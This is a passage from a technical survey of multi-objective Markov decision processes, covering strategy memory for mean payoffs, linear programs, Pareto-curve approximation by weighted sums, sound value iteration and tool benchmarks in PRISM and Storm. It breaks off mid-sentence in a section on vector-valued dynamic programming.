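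For expected long-run average payoffs, Brázdil and colleagues show that memoryless strategies sometimes cannot even approximate an achievable payoff vector. Their example is the two-loop process without the move back from s₂ to s₁. A memoryless strategy either stays in s₁ or eventually leaves it for good, so its expected payoff vector is (1, 0) or (0, 1), and the same is true of every pure strategy. Tossing a coin once to decide whether to stay in s₁ or move to s₂ still gives (0.5, 0.5). Achieving even (0.4, 0.4) takes both memory and randomisation.

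The example refuted a claim published in 2007 by Krishnendu Chatterjee, who later co-wrote the paper with the example. He had claimed that memoryless randomised strategies can approximate every point of the Pareto curve for expected mean payoffs. His 2007 paper also gave an algorithm, in the complexity class NP, for finding a memoryless strategy that achieves a given vector. The corrected result replaces this algorithm with one that runs in polynomial time. Researchers in applied probability had mostly avoided the problem by assuming that every strategy visits all states infinitely often, in which case memoryless strategies are enough.

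### A linear program in two parts

The corrected algorithm looks for strategies with two phases. In the transient phase, the strategy heads for the end components where it will spend the rest of the play. In the stationary phase, it stays in one of them and uses its actions in fixed proportions. The program has three groups of non-negative variables:

- y(s, a) is the expected number of times that the strategy uses action a in state s during the transient phase.
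- q(s) is the probability that it switches to the stationary phase in state s.
- x(s, a) is the long-run share of steps, averaged over all plays, in which it uses a in s.

The transient flow has to balance in every state s:

start(s) + Σ δ(s′, a′)(s) · y(s′, a′) = Σₐ y(s, a) + q(s).

This is the flow equation for reachability with an extra way out, the switch. The stationary flow has to balance too, but nothing enters it from outside:

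Σₐ x(s, a) = Σ δ(s′, a′)(s) · x(s′, a′).

These equations have no start term, so they do not reflect which end components the process can reach. A third group of equations therefore connects the two flows. For every maximal end component C, meaning one that no larger end component contains, the sum of q(s) over the states of C must equal the sum of x(s, a) over its state-action pairs. The probabilities q(s) of the states in end components must add up to 1. The payoff constraints are Σ rᵢ(s, a) · x(s, a) ≥ bᵢ for each i.

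In the process without the move back, each state with its loop is a maximal end component. The solution for (0.5, 0.5) has x = 1/2 for each loop, q(s₁) = q(s₂) = 1/2, and y = 1/2 for the move. Normalising a solution as before gives a strategy. On a visit to s in the transient phase, the strategy switches phase with probability q(s) divided by q(s) + Σₐ y(s, a), and otherwise picks an action in proportion to y(s, a). After the switch, it picks actions in proportion to x(s, a). The strategy uses one bit of memory to record the phase.

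A solution of the program may not translate directly into a strategy with the right payoffs when the stationary flow falls into separate pieces within one end component. In the original two-loop process, both states belong to the same maximal end component, so the program only requires q(s₁) + q(s₂) = 1, and q(s₁) = 1 with x = 1/2 for each loop is a solution. A strategy built from this solution would switch in s₁, stay there forever and get (1, 0). Brázdil and colleagues therefore solve a second program, which keeps x and recomputes y and q so that the probability of switching in each piece equals that piece's share of x. This program always has a solution, because a strategy can reach any state of an end component from any other with probability 1.

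Conversely, every strategy that achieves b gives a solution x. The long-run shares of its actions may not converge, so x is defined as their limits along a sequence of times for which they all converge. Up to any time T, the expected numbers of arrivals in a state and departures from it differ by at most 1. Divided by T, this difference tends to 0 as T grows, which gives the stationary equation. The payoff constraints hold because the mean payoff is a lower limit and so never exceeds the limit along the chosen times.

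Achievability under the expectation reading is therefore decidable in polynomial time, and one bit of memory with random updates is enough. Finite memory also suffices for strategies that may randomise only over actions, since they can simulate a coin toss by choosing randomly between two actions. To test whether an achievable vector b lies on the Pareto curve, one maximises the sum of all payoffs subject to the program's constraints, and b is on the curve exactly when the maximum equals b₁ + … + b_d.

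### Requirements on single plays

Within a single end component, the same bounds are achievable under both readings. If a strategy that stays in the component has an expected vector of at least b, then another strategy gets at least b on almost every play. Brázdil and colleagues build this second strategy from a sequence of memoryless strategies that use every action of the component and whose action frequencies converge to the solution x. It follows them one after another for longer and longer periods, each long enough to outweigh everything before it and the fluctuations at the start of the next one.

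This gives a polynomial-time algorithm for the satisfaction reading. For each maximal end component, a linear program with the stationary equations and the payoff constraints determines whether the component is good for b. The largest probability of getting b is then the largest probability of reaching a good component, and computing this is a problem with one payoff.

Here a strategy only has to reach the good end components and stay there, without splitting its plays between end components in given proportions. A memoryless randomised strategy can therefore always get within ε of b in every coordinate with the required probability, although achieving b exactly may require infinite memory.

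The Pareto curve of the combinations (ν, b) can have gaps. As b varies, its best probability changes only when some component stops being good for b, so only finitely many probabilities occur on the curve. In the process without the move back, the curve consists of the two isolated points (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), leaving out the trivial case ν = 0. Under the expectation reading, the curve is the whole segment between (1, 0) and (0, 1).

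A play with ever longer stays has the right average, but the wait for the second payoff can become arbitrarily long. Window mean payoffs limit this wait by requiring the average to reach a threshold within a window of bounded length, repeatedly along the play. The growing stays violate this requirement for every fixed window length, because the stays in s₁ eventually last longer than the window. *Optimising expectation with guarantees for window mean payoff in Markov decision processes* (2025) combines the expected value of this payoff with guarantees. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies strategies that meet one requirement on every play and another with probability 1, or with probability arbitrarily close to 1.

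### Both readings at once

An investor may want the highest expected return and also a probability of at least 95% of not losing money in the long run. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Křetínská and Křetínský, 2015) handles such combinations with one linear program. With several payoffs, the probability requirement can be joint or conjunctive. Under a joint requirement, a play must meet all the thresholds at once with probability at least p. Under a conjunctive requirement, each threshold cᵢ must be met with its own probability of at least pᵢ, so different plays may meet different thresholds.

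For the conjunctive case, the program splits the stationary flow according to the set N of thresholds that a play is meant to meet. Each variable x(s, a) becomes a family of variables x_N(s, a), one for each N, and the switching probabilities split in the same way. Two groups of constraints are new. For every maximal end component C, every N and every i in N, with sums over the state-action pairs of C,

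Σ rᵢ(s, a) · x_N(s, a) ≥ cᵢ · Σ x_N(s, a).

This means that plays committed to threshold i reach it. The total of x_N(s, a) over all state-action pairs and all sets N that contain i must also be at least pᵢ.

Their running example extends the two-loop process. From a new start state, one action leads to the two loops. Another leads with probability 1/2 to a state u, where the payoffs are (4, 0) forever, and otherwise back to the start. The expected payoff vector has to be at least (1.1, 0.5), and each payoff has to reach 0.5 with probability at least 0.8. Let p be the probability of ending in u. The two payoffs add up to 4 in u and to at most 1 in the loops, so the expected sum is at most 1 + 3p. This sum has to be at least 1.1 + 0.5 = 1.6, so p ≥ 0.2. The second payoff is 0 in u and has to reach 0.5 with probability at least 0.8, so p ≤ 0.2 as well.

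The remaining 80% of plays must all reach 0.5 on the second payoff, and at least 60% of all plays must reach 0.5 on both. Those 60% need exactly (0.5, 0.5), which requires stays of growing length. To meet the required expected values, the last 20% must get (0, 1). A strategy that meets the requirement therefore has to behave in two different ways within the same end component, and it chooses between them at random when it arrives there.

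Even for a single payoff, combining the readings can require more complicated strategies. With either reading alone, a pure memoryless strategy is enough. But suppose that staying in the start state pays 2 per step forever, while leaving leads to a payoff of 10 or 0 with equal probability. The expected payoff must be at least 3, and the payoff must be at least 1 with probability at least 0.55. If the strategy stays forever with probability p, these conditions become 2p + 5(1 − p) ≥ 3 and p + (1 − p)/2 ≥ 0.55, so p must lie between 0.1 and 2/3. A memoryless strategy stays forever with probability 0 or 1, so the decision maker must choose at random whether to stay and remember the choice. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example with the same range for p.

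The table lists the complexity of each variant when bounds on the expected payoffs come on top.

| Requirement on single plays | Time to decide | Strategies for exact solutions |
|---|---|---|
| One payoff, probability 1 | Polynomial | Pure and memoryless |
| One payoff, any probability | Polynomial | Finite memory and randomisation |
| Several payoffs, joint | Polynomial | Infinite memory in general |
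| Several payoffs, conjunctive | Polynomial in the process, exponential in the number of payoffs | Infinite memory in general |
| Joint and conjunctive together | As for conjunctive; NP-hard | Infinite memory in general |

The exponential factor comes from the number of sets N. A joint requirement needs only two classes of plays, those that meet all thresholds and those that do not.

The hardness proof encodes the satisfiability problem for logical formulas. The process is a ring with one state for each of m variables, and in each state the strategy chooses "true" or "false". The conjunctive requirements are that each of the 2m choices has a long-run frequency of at least 1/m with probability at least 1/2. A play visits each state once every m steps, so almost every play has to settle on one value for each variable. There is also a joint requirement that these values make all clauses of the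 formula true with probability at least 1/2. The proof relies on both kinds of requirement, so it does not show that conjunctive requirements with expected payoffs are hard.

### Average and total rewards together

Some problems combine a lasting benefit with a one-off cost. For example, the operator of a computer cluster may want to keep many machines working in the long run while buying few repair units in total. Quatmann and Katoen (2020), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Long-run Average and Total Rewards*, reduce such mixtures to a single total reward. Their method also covers Markov automata, in which the time between events is random and continuous.

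The method optimises a weighted sum of the payoffs. For mean payoffs, this sum equals the mean payoff of the weighted sum of the rewards if the running averages converge, as they do under every memoryless strategy. Quatmann and Katoen define the mean payoff with the upper limit and state the equality for all strategies, but it fails for some with infinite memory. In the two-loop process, a strategy whose k-th stay lasts k! steps gives both payoffs an upper limit of 1, while the equally weighted reward has an average of 1/2. With the lower limit the method is sound, because the weighted sum of the payoffs never exceeds the mean payoff of the weighted reward, and the two are equal under some pure memoryless strategy that is optimal for that reward.

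Total rewards need two assumptions. Every expected total must have a finite supremum, and the rewards for each total must have the same sign in all end components. Inside end components, these rewards are then zero or negative. A strategy that pays such a cost again and again ends up with a total of minus infinity, so a useful strategy settles where it pays none. The algorithm uses this as follows:

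1. Find the maximal end components in which all the total rewards are zero.
2. For each such component C, compute the best weighted mean payoff v(C) of a strategy that stays in C.
3. Merge each component into a single state. Keep the actions that leave it, and add a final state and an action for staying forever, as in the program for total rewards. The action pays v(C) once.
4. Maximise the expected total of these payments and the weighted total rewards, over the strategies that reach the final state with probability 1.
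5. Translate the result into a pure memoryless strategy for the original process.

Step 4 must require the process to reach the final state, because a cost with weight 0 does not appear in the sum and the strategy could otherwise incur it forever.

In one example, the process can try to reach a region with a mean payoff of 4. Each attempt lowers the total payoff by 1 and fails with probability 1/2, so the expected total payoff is −2. The alternative has a mean payoff of 3 and a total payoff of 0. The Pareto curve is the segment between (4, −2) and (3, 0). With weight w on the mean payoff and 1 − w on the total, the first option is better when w is above 2/3. Each run of the algorithm gives one point for one choice of weights, and runs with other weights approximate the whole curve. Since there are finitely many pure memoryless strategies, the achievable set has finitely many corners, as it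 does for mean payoffs alone.

### Software

*MultiGain* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2015) extended PRISM to handle several mean payoffs and to approximate Pareto curves for two. Quatmann and Katoen implemented their own method in Storm, another program for checking probabilistic systems, and compared it with MultiGain under limits of two hours and 32 GB of memory. On a model with about 30,000 states, Storm took 3.7 seconds to approximate the curve and MultiGain took 859. With about 700,000 states, Storm took 91 seconds and MultiGain exceeded the time limit. With about 10 million states, Storm took 53 minutes and MultiGain ran out of memory. MultiGain spent most of its time solving linear programs, which suggests that Storm is faster because it computes iteratively.

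The number of payoffs limited Storm more than the number of states did. On one family of models, Storm took 1.2 seconds for three payoffs and 177 states, 109 seconds for four payoffs and 945 states, and more than two hours for five payoffs and 4,833 states. Quatmann and Katoen attribute the slowdown partly to their simple code for the geometry of the payoff set. Combining mean payoffs with total rewards took about as long as using mean payoffs alone. On a model of the computer cluster with about 2 million states, Storm took 55 minutes to approximate the trade-off between one mean payoff and one total reward.

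In *MULTIGAIN 2.0*, Bals, Evangelidis and colleagues (2023) extended the linear program to temporal properties and to bounds on the share of time spent in given states. The new version approximates Pareto curves for any number of payoffs, though they note that Storm handles several mean payoffs more efficiently. Queries that combined a mean payoff with a temporal property and bounds on time shares took between 5 and 81 seconds on 64 × 64 grids, depending on the temporal property, and between 107 and 883 seconds on 128 × 128 grids.

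An example from their paper shows how a user can misread an answer about expected values. An agent on a 3 × 3 grid puts out recurring fires in two cells. It must fetch a watering can before entering either cell, and it must spend at least 25% of its time at home. The program finds that the largest expected share of time the agent can spend in the burning cells is 0.5. But the program's strategy settles at random into one of two separate cycles, only one of which passes through home. The agent therefore meets the 25% bound on average, but in some plays it eventually stops returning home.

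The tool offers options for users who want more regular strategies. One restricts the long-run behaviour to a single end component, so that the strategy can merge separate cycles into one behaviour. Another uses mixed-integer programming to search for pure strategies with finite memory. A third handles temporal properties that a strategy can satisfy together with the other bounds only by visiting certain states less and less often, which requires infinite memory. The user limits the average number of steps between such visits, and the tool computes how much the bounds must be relaxed for a finite-memory strategy to exist.

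## Approximating the Pareto curve with weighted sums

Each linear program in the previous sections solves one query. The answer to a Pareto query is the whole curve, which can have too many corners to list. Software therefore computes a small number of points whose mixtures come close to the curve. Luo and Pappas (2026) compute exact curves for average costs in *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes*, but observe that much of the literature approximates the curve by solving problems whose single payoff is a weighted sum of the original ones.

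### Curves with too many corners

Etessami and colleagues prove that for some processes with n states, the Pareto curve for two reachability payoffs has n^Ω(log n) corners. The exponent grows at least in proportion to log n, so the number of corners eventually exceeds every polynomial in n. If the exponent were exactly log₂ n, a process with 1,024 states would have 1,024¹⁰ corners, or about 10³⁰.

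The proof starts from a routing problem. Every edge of a graph has two weights, such as time and money, and a traveller wants a route from a start node to a destination that keeps both totals low. The best route depends on how much money an hour is worth to the traveller. Earlier researchers had constructed graphs in which the best route changes n^Ω(log n) times as this exchange rate varies. The nodes of these graphs lie in layers 0 to n, and every edge leads from one layer to the next.

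Etessami and colleagues turn such a graph into a process with two targets, R and B. Each node becomes a state, and each edge from u to v becomes an action in u. The action leads to v with probability 1/2, to R with a small probability r(u, v), to B with a small probability b(u, v), and otherwise to a dead end. For an edge that leaves layer i and has the first cost c(u, v),

r(u, v) = 2ⁱ · (2h − c(u, v)) / (8h · 2ⁿ),

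where h is the largest cost in the graph. The formula for b(u, v) is the same with the second cost.

A play is still on its route in layer i with probability 1/2ⁱ, which cancels the factor 2ⁱ. A route with total first cost C therefore reaches R with probability (2hn − C)/(8h · 2ⁿ), so a lower cost gives a higher probability. The second cost determines the probability of reaching B in the same way. Because the relation is linear, the corners of the two Pareto curves correspond one to one. No algorithm can list all the corners in polynomial time.

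### Two measures of closeness

Etessami and colleagues use a notion of approximation that Papadimitriou and Yannakakis studied in 2000 for optimisation problems in general. An ε-approximate Pareto curve is a set of achievable vectors that contains, for every achievable vector r, a vector t with r ≤ (1 + ε)t in every component. In the three-action example, six vectors are enough for ε = 0.1. One of them, (0.48, 0.512), covers the corner (0.5, 0.5) because multiplying it by 1.1 gives (0.528, 0.5632).

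For a fixed number of payoffs, an algorithm can compute such a set in time polynomial in the size of the process and in 1/ε. One such algorithm builds a grid whose values for each payoff are 0 and 1, 1/(1 + ε), 1/(1 + ε)² and so on, down to some very small number. It then uses the linear program to test whether each grid vector is achievable. Rounding an achievable vector down to the grid gives another achievable vector and lowers each component by a factor of at most 1 + ε, so the achievable grid vectors form an ε-approximate curve.

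The grid can stop at a value whose number of digits is polynomial in the size of the process. It doesn't have to include smaller positive values, because if a vector has such a small component, mixing in a little of the best strategy for that payoff raises the component while lowering the others at most slightly.

The grid grows exponentially with the number of payoffs. With ε = 0.1 and values down to one in a million, it has about 145 values per payoff, which gives about 21,000 vectors for two payoffs and 3 million for three.

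Software usually measures closeness by distance instead. It stops when every vector that might still be achievable lies within a threshold, such as 10⁻⁴, of a vector already found to be achievable. This also works for negative payoffs, and mixtures of the computed vectors count, so the three corners describe the curve of the three-action example exactly. But the distance depends on the units. For an energy payoff, the same threshold is a thousand times stricter in joules than in kilojoules. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ is also too coarse to compare failure probabilities of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, which the multiplicative notion distinguishes.

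### Inner and outer bounds

The algorithm of Forejt and colleagues approximates the curve by solving problems with a single payoff. Each run takes non-negative weights w₁, …, w_d that add up to 1 and finds a strategy that maximises the weighted sum of the payoffs. Let v be the maximum and p the expected payoff vector of this strategy.

The run shows that the vector p is achievable and that no achievable vector q has a weighted sum w₁q₁ + … + w_dq_d greater than v. With two payoffs, this rules out every point beyond a line through p, called the supporting line.

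The inner bound consists of all mixtures of the vectors found so far and everything below them. The outer bound consists of all vectors that no supporting line has ruled out. The achievable set always lies between the two bounds, so the user can stop after any run and still have a correct, if imprecise, answer. Quatmann and Katoen show that this remains true when the solver is inexact, as long as v is not below the true maximum and p is achievable.

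For two payoffs, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Run with the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1).
2. Sort the vectors found by their first component. For each pair of neighbours, compute the point where their supporting lines meet.
3. If all these points are within the threshold of the inner bound, stop.
4. Otherwise, pick a point that is too far away and choose the weights for which its two neighbours have the same weighted sum. Run with these weights and return to step 2.

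The run in step 4 either finds a vector beyond the side that joins the two neighbours or shows that this side belongs to the curve. There are finitely many corners and sides, so the algorithm stops even with a threshold of 0 if its arithmetic is exact. The runs in step 1 ignore any payoff with weight 0, so they may return a vector below the curve when several strategies tie. Such a vector is still achievable, so the bounds remain valid.

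### A run on the three-action example

The table shows the algorithm on the three-action example. The probabilities of reaching P₁ and P₂ are x and y, and the last column gives the largest distance between the inner bound and a point where supporting lines meet.

| Run | Weights | Best action | Vector found | Region ruled out | Largest distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | a₁ | (0.6, 0) | x > 0.6 | |
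| 2 | (0, 1) | a₂ | (0, 0.8) | y > 0.8 | 0.48 |
| 3 | (4/7, 3/7) | a₃ | (0.5, 0.5) | 4x + 3y > 3.5 | 0.14 |
| 4 | (3/8, 5/8) | a₂ or a₃ | none new | 3x + 5y > 4 | 0.07 |
| 5 | (5/6, 1/6) | a₁ or a₃ | none new | 5x + y > 3 | 0 |

After two runs, the supporting lines meet at (0.6, 0.8). The weights (4/7, 3/7) give the vectors (0.6, 0) and (0, 0.8) the same weighted sum, about 0.34. Action a₃ scores 0.5 under these weights, so run 3 returns (0.5, 0.5). Its supporting line cuts off the point (0.6, 0.8) and creates two new corners, (0.275, 0.8) and (0.6, 0.367). In runs 4 and 5, no action has a higher weighted sum than the two neighbouring points, so both segments of the inner bound lie on the curve and the bounds coincide.

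We can also use the bounds to answer numerical queries before the algorithm finishes. Suppose we want the maximum probability of reaching P₁ when the probability of reaching P₂ must be at least 0.7. After run 3, the inner bound shows that this maximum is at least 1/6, and the outer bound shows that it is at most 0.35. Run 4 lowers the upper value to 1/6, so the maximum is 1/6.

For achievability queries, the algorithm can choose weights to suit the given vector. Forejt and colleagues first optimise each payoff on its own. After that, they use a small linear program to find the weights under which the given vector exceeds the best vector found so far by the largest margin. For (0.3, 0.6), the third run uses (4/7, 3/7) and finds (0.5, 0.5). The answer is yes, because a mixture of (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.8) achieves the given vector. The decision maker can realise this mixture by drawing one of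 the two strategies at the start. For (0.4, 0.6), a fourth run uses (3/8, 5/8). These are the weights in the earlier certificate that this vector is not achievable, so the answer is no.

If a target vector is not achievable, a designer may want to know the nearest one that is, which for (0.4, 0.6) is about (0.382, 0.571). Robinson and Su have proposed a method for finding it in planning for teams of agents. *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking for Real-Time Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2026) goes beyond weighted sums by optimising convex functions of several total rewards under constraints.

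With three or more payoffs, planes replace lines and flat faces replace sides. Quatmann and Katoen first refine the faces of the inner bound that lie farthest from the edge of the outer bound.

The method needs every payoff to have a finite supremum, since otherwise the maximum v can be infinite. Quatmann and Katoen show that one can leave out a payoff with an infinite supremum if no strategy can make it arbitrarily bad. As in the earlier example with an infinite expected reward, a strategy can meet any bound on this payoff while barely worsening the others.

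### Value iteration for the weighted payoff

Each run requires the solution of a problem with one payoff. Forejt and colleagues solve it with value iteration, which starts with x(s) = 0 for every state and repeatedly replaces all the values by

x(s) = maxₐ [ Σᵢ wᵢ · rᵢ(s, a) + Σ δ(s, a)(s′) · x(s′) ],

where the last sum runs over the next states s′. After k rounds, x(s) is the largest expected weighted reward that a strategy can collect from s in k steps. The procedure stops when no value changes by more than a threshold, which is 10⁻⁶ by default in PRISM. It then repeats the computation for each payoff separately, without the maximum, using the actions that the strategy picks. This gives the vector p. A reachability payoff becomes a reward of 1 for the first visit to a target, and the states of the process have to record which targets the play has already visited.

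Value iteration can also handle payoffs with step bounds, such as whether the message arrives within 100 steps or how much energy is used in the first 50. A linear program would need a separate copy of the process for every step up to the bound, which is usually impractical. Forejt and colleagues use three phases to combine payoffs with and without step bounds.

Suppose a sender transmits a message until it arrives. A strong signal uses 3 units of energy and gets through with probability 0.8. A weak signal uses 1 unit and gets through with probability 0.5. The payoffs are the probability that the message arrives within two attempts and the negative of the total energy used. With weights 5/6 and 1/6, arrival within two attempts is worth 5 units of energy, so we can measure the weighted sum in units of energy.

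The first phase considers only payoffs without a step bound and finds the best strategy for the time after all bounds have expired. In the example, only energy then matters. A message needs 2 units on average with weak signals and 3.75 with strong ones, so the sender should use weak signals.

The second phase computes the value of each of these payoffs under the strategy from the first phase. Here the value of the energy payoff is −2.

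The third phase starts at the last step that has a bound and works backwards to step 1. A payoff counts in step j if it has no bound or a bound of at least j. On the second attempt, a strong signal is worth 0.8 · 5 − 3 − 0.2 · 2 = 0.6 and a weak one 0.5 · 5 − 1 − 0.5 · 2 = 0.5, so the strong signal is better. On the first attempt, a strong signal is worth 4 − 3 + 0.2 · 0.6 = 1.12 and a weak one 2.5 − 1 + 0.5 · 0.6 = 1.8.

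The best strategy is therefore to send a weak signal, then a strong one just before the deadline, and weak ones after that. The message arrives in time with probability 0.9 and uses 2.7 units of energy on average. The third phase takes exactly as many rounds as the largest step bound, so it needs no test for convergence. But the strategy must keep track of time until the last bound has passed.

The computation stores several numbers for each state, which can exhaust memory for large models. Forejt and colleagues save space by overwriting old values as soon as new ones are available, which also speeds up convergence. They can also skip one payoff and recover its value from the weighted sum and the other payoffs.

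### How much faster it is

Forejt and colleagues added the algorithm to PRISM and compared it with their linear programming implementation from the previous year. They ran both on a computer with 8 GB of memory. Some of the test problems came from verifying systems in parts, and involved Zeroconf, a protocol by which devices choose network addresses, and the consensus protocol from the section on achievability. Others came from models of a task scheduler, agents that form teams and a power manager. The table shows times for numerical queries on some of the models.

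| Model | States | Linear programming | Weighted sums |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeroconf | 29,572 | 5.3 s | 1.7 s |
| Task scheduler | 31,965 | 59 s | 6.1 s |
| Consensus, three processes | 61,017 | 144 s | 0.87 s |
| Team formation, two payoffs | 96,665 | 11.6 s | 1.1 s |
| Consensus, three processes | 181,129 | out of memory | 2.8 s |
| Task scheduler | 2,457,510 | out of memory | 3,939 s |

The largest speed-up was more than 150-fold, on the consensus model with 61,017 states. The largest model that the new method solved had over 20 times as many states as the largest that linear programming solved. The power manager has step bounds of 100 to 300, so linear programming could not be used. The new method computed the power manager's Pareto curves in less than 0.4 seconds.

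The method is fast because it needs few runs. Numerical queries took between 2 and 8 runs, and complete curves for two payoffs took between 2 and 11, with a distance threshold of 10⁻⁴. None of these models produced curves with very many corners like those Etessami and colleagues constructed. Computing the curve took much longer with a third payoff. For the team-formation model with 907,993 states, it took 6 runs and 12.7 seconds with two payoffs, and 57 runs and 142 seconds with three.

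The comparison slightly favours value iteration, because its stopping rule does not guarantee a bound on the error. Forejt and colleagues report that smaller thresholds gave very similar results on their models, but this does not hold for every process.

### When value iteration stops too early

Suppose that a state leads back to itself with probability 0.9999. When the process leaves, it reaches the target with probability 3/4 and a dead end with probability 1/4, so the true probability of reaching the target is 0.75. Value iteration computes 0.75 · (1 − 0.9999ᵏ) after k rounds. If it stops once the value changes by less than 10⁻⁶ in a round, it stops after about 43,000 rounds with a value of about 0.74. The remaining error is roughly the last change divided by the probability of leaving, which is 10⁻⁴, so a threshold of 10⁻⁶ allows an error of 10⁻².

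The model checkers PRISM and Storm have this problem too. In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran both on a small process in which the best probability is 0.75. Both returned 0.7248 with a threshold of 10⁻⁶ and 0.7497 with a threshold of 10⁻⁸. A user who does not know the right answer cannot tell which threshold is small enough.

Such errors can invalidate the bounds on the Pareto curve. With non-negative rewards, value iteration approaches the true value from below. The vectors it finds are still achievable, but v may be too small, so the supporting line may cut off achievable vectors. In the example with the loop, the program would report that a probability of 0.745 is not achievable. With costs, which are negative rewards, value iteration approaches the true value from above. The supporting lines are then correct, but the inner bound may contain vectors that no strategy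 achieves.

Interval iteration, which Haddad and Monmege proposed, computes a lower and an upper value for every state. For reachability probabilities, the lower values start at 0 and the upper values at 1. The procedure stops when the two are close enough and returns their midpoint. Before iterating, it has to merge each end component into a single state, since otherwise a state with an action that leads back to itself would keep the upper value 1 forever. In the example with the true value 0.75, interval iteration gave a correct answer in both tools but needed about 300,000 rounds. For expected rewards, finding an initial upper value takes extra work.

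Quatmann and Katoen's sound value iteration does not need starting values. For each state s, it computes the probability rₖ(s) of reaching the target within k steps and the probability uₖ(s) that the play is still undecided after k steps. Suppose first that there are no choices to make, and let V be the largest true probability among the undecided states, attained in state m. A play from m that is still undecided after k steps reaches the target with probability at most V, so

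V ≤ rₖ(m) + uₖ(m) · V, and therefore V ≤ rₖ(m) / (1 − uₖ(m)).

Because the state m is unknown, the procedure uses the largest of these fractions over all undecided states as the upper bound and the smallest as the lower bound. In the example with the loop, the only fraction after one round is 0.000075/0.0001 = 0.75, so both bounds equal the exact answer. Quatmann and Katoen extend the method to processes with choices and report that it was about 20% faster on average.

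*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) runs ordinary value iteration, then guesses slightly larger values and checks whether they are upper bounds. The check applies the update rule to the guess. If no value rises, the guess is at least as large as the true values. The numbers h(s) in the certificates of Baier and colleagues satisfy the same condition. If the check fails, value iteration continues with a smaller threshold, followed by a new guess. In the example with the loop, every guess below 0.75 fails. Difficult cases can take many attempts and more time than interval iteration. On most known models, however, ordinary value iteration is already accurate, and the check adds only moderate extra work.

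The Pareto algorithm can use any of these methods. It has to take the upper value for v and the lower values for the components of p, and then both bounds are correct.

### Computing curves component by component

Even value iteration fails when a process does not fit into memory, which happens at around 10⁸ states. Large models often consist of smaller components, many of which may be identical. *Pareto Curves for Compositionally Model Checking String Diagrams of MDPs* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) uses this structure to maximise the probability of reaching a single goal. Each component has entrances and exits, and a diagram specifies which exit leads to which entrance.

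The best strategy inside a room depends on the probability of reaching the goal from each exit. Suppose that the three-action example is one room of a larger building, with exits P₁ and P₂. If the goal is reachable with probability 0.8 from P₁ and 0.3 from P₂, then a₁, a₂ and a₃ reach it with probabilities 0.48, 0.24 and 0.55, so a₃ is best. If the exit probabilities are instead 0.9 and 0.1, a₁ is best with 0.54. The rest of the building thus determines a weight for each exit. The Pareto curve of the room contains a best choice for every such weight vector, so one can compute it without knowing the rest of the building.

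Watanabe and colleagues use the weighted-sum algorithm to compute inner and outer bounds for each entrance of each component. They then replace the component with two small shortcut processes, one for each bound. Each entrance of a shortcut process has one action for every corner of the bound, which leads directly to the exits with the probabilities given by that corner. For the room above, the exact shortcut has three actions, however many states the room has. Connecting the inner shortcuts of all components gives a process whose best value is a lower bound for the whole system, and connecting the outer shortcuts gives an upper bound.

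The error in the result depends on how the components are connected. Without loops, it stays limited. In an example by Watanabe and colleagues, the bounds for two components have gaps of 0.1 and 0.05, and the system in which one leads to the other has a gap of 0.165, between 0.33 and 0.495. Loops can make the error much larger. Suppose a component sends the play back to its entrance with probability 0.99 and leaves towards the goal with a probability between 0.001 and 0.009. The total probability of reaching the goal is then between 0.001/0.01 = 0.1 and 0.009/0.01 = 0.9, so the gap grows from 0.008 to 0.8. Errors can also disappear, for instance when the best strategy never enters the component with the imprecise bounds.

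Watanabe and colleagues tested their method in Storm with 16 GB of memory and a 15-minute limit. The largest example they solved was a 250 × 250 grid of rooms with one-way doors, which had about 660 million states but only 14 different kinds of room. With a local threshold of 10⁻⁴, the method took 141 seconds, while the ordinary approach ran out of memory. On a chain of rooms with 21 million states, the method took 22 seconds and the ordinary approach took 258. Computing the exact curve for each room exceeded the time or memory limit on every benchmark.

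These models suit the method because they repeat a few components many times. The method did badly on grids with doors that open in both directions, where a room has four exits and the weighted-sum algorithm has to approximate a curve in four dimensions. On one such grid, with only 850,000 states, the ordinary approach took 19 seconds and the new method exceeded 15 minutes. The choice of local threshold also matters. On a grid of dice games with about 330 million states, a threshold of 10⁻² left an error of 1, which makes the bounds useless. A threshold of 10⁻⁴ reduced the error to 0.0007 and increased the time from 46 to 88 seconds.

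Much of this work computes parts of the curves that are never needed for the rest of the system. *Compositional Value Iteration with Pareto Caching* (Watanabe, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2024) therefore starts from the goal and moves backwards through the system. It uses the current estimates for a component's exits as weights, so each problem has only one payoff. The algorithm stores the vectors and supporting lines for each kind of component and reuses them for similar weight vectors.

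In the three-action example, suppose that the algorithm has already solved the weights (0.8, 0.3), with the result 0.55 and the vector (0.5, 0.5), and now needs the result for (0.75, 0.3). The stored vector gives a lower bound of 0.75 · 0.5 + 0.3 · 0.5 = 0.525. For the upper bound, the algorithm maximises 0.75x + 0.3y over the stored outer bound, given by 0.8x + 0.3y ≤ 0.55 and x + y ≤ 1. The maximum is also 0.525, so no new run is necessary. For the weights (0.9, 0.1), the stored results give only a range from 0.5 to about 0.62. If this is too imprecise, the algorithm runs value iteration again and stores the new result.

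Watanabe and colleagues give two rules for stopping the whole computation, one based on the guess-and-check idea of optimistic value iteration and the other on the stored bounds. They prove that the result has the required precision whenever the algorithm stops, but not that it always stops. *Compositional Verification of Almost-Sure Büchi Objectives in MDPs* (2025) extends the approach to the goal of visiting certain states infinitely often with probability 1.

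## Computing the exact Pareto curve

With a threshold of 0, the weighted-sum algorithm finds the exact curve for two payoffs, but it solves at least one optimisation problem for every corner. Two other families of methods are also exact. One extends value iteration from numbers to sets of vectors, and the other starts at one corner of the payoff set and moves along the edges to the remaining corners.

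### Dynamic programming over sets of vectors

For a single payoff, value iteration stores one number for each state. For several payoffs, D. J. White proposed in 1982 to store a set of vectors for each state. This set contains the payoff vectors of pure strategies that no other pure strategy's vector dominates, where u dominates v if u ≥ v and u ≠ v. Mordechai Henig published a paper on vector-valued dynamic programming in 1983.

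Let Vₖ(s) be this set for a process that ends after k steps, so V₀(s) contains only the zero vector. For discounted sums with a common factor λ, the sets satisfy

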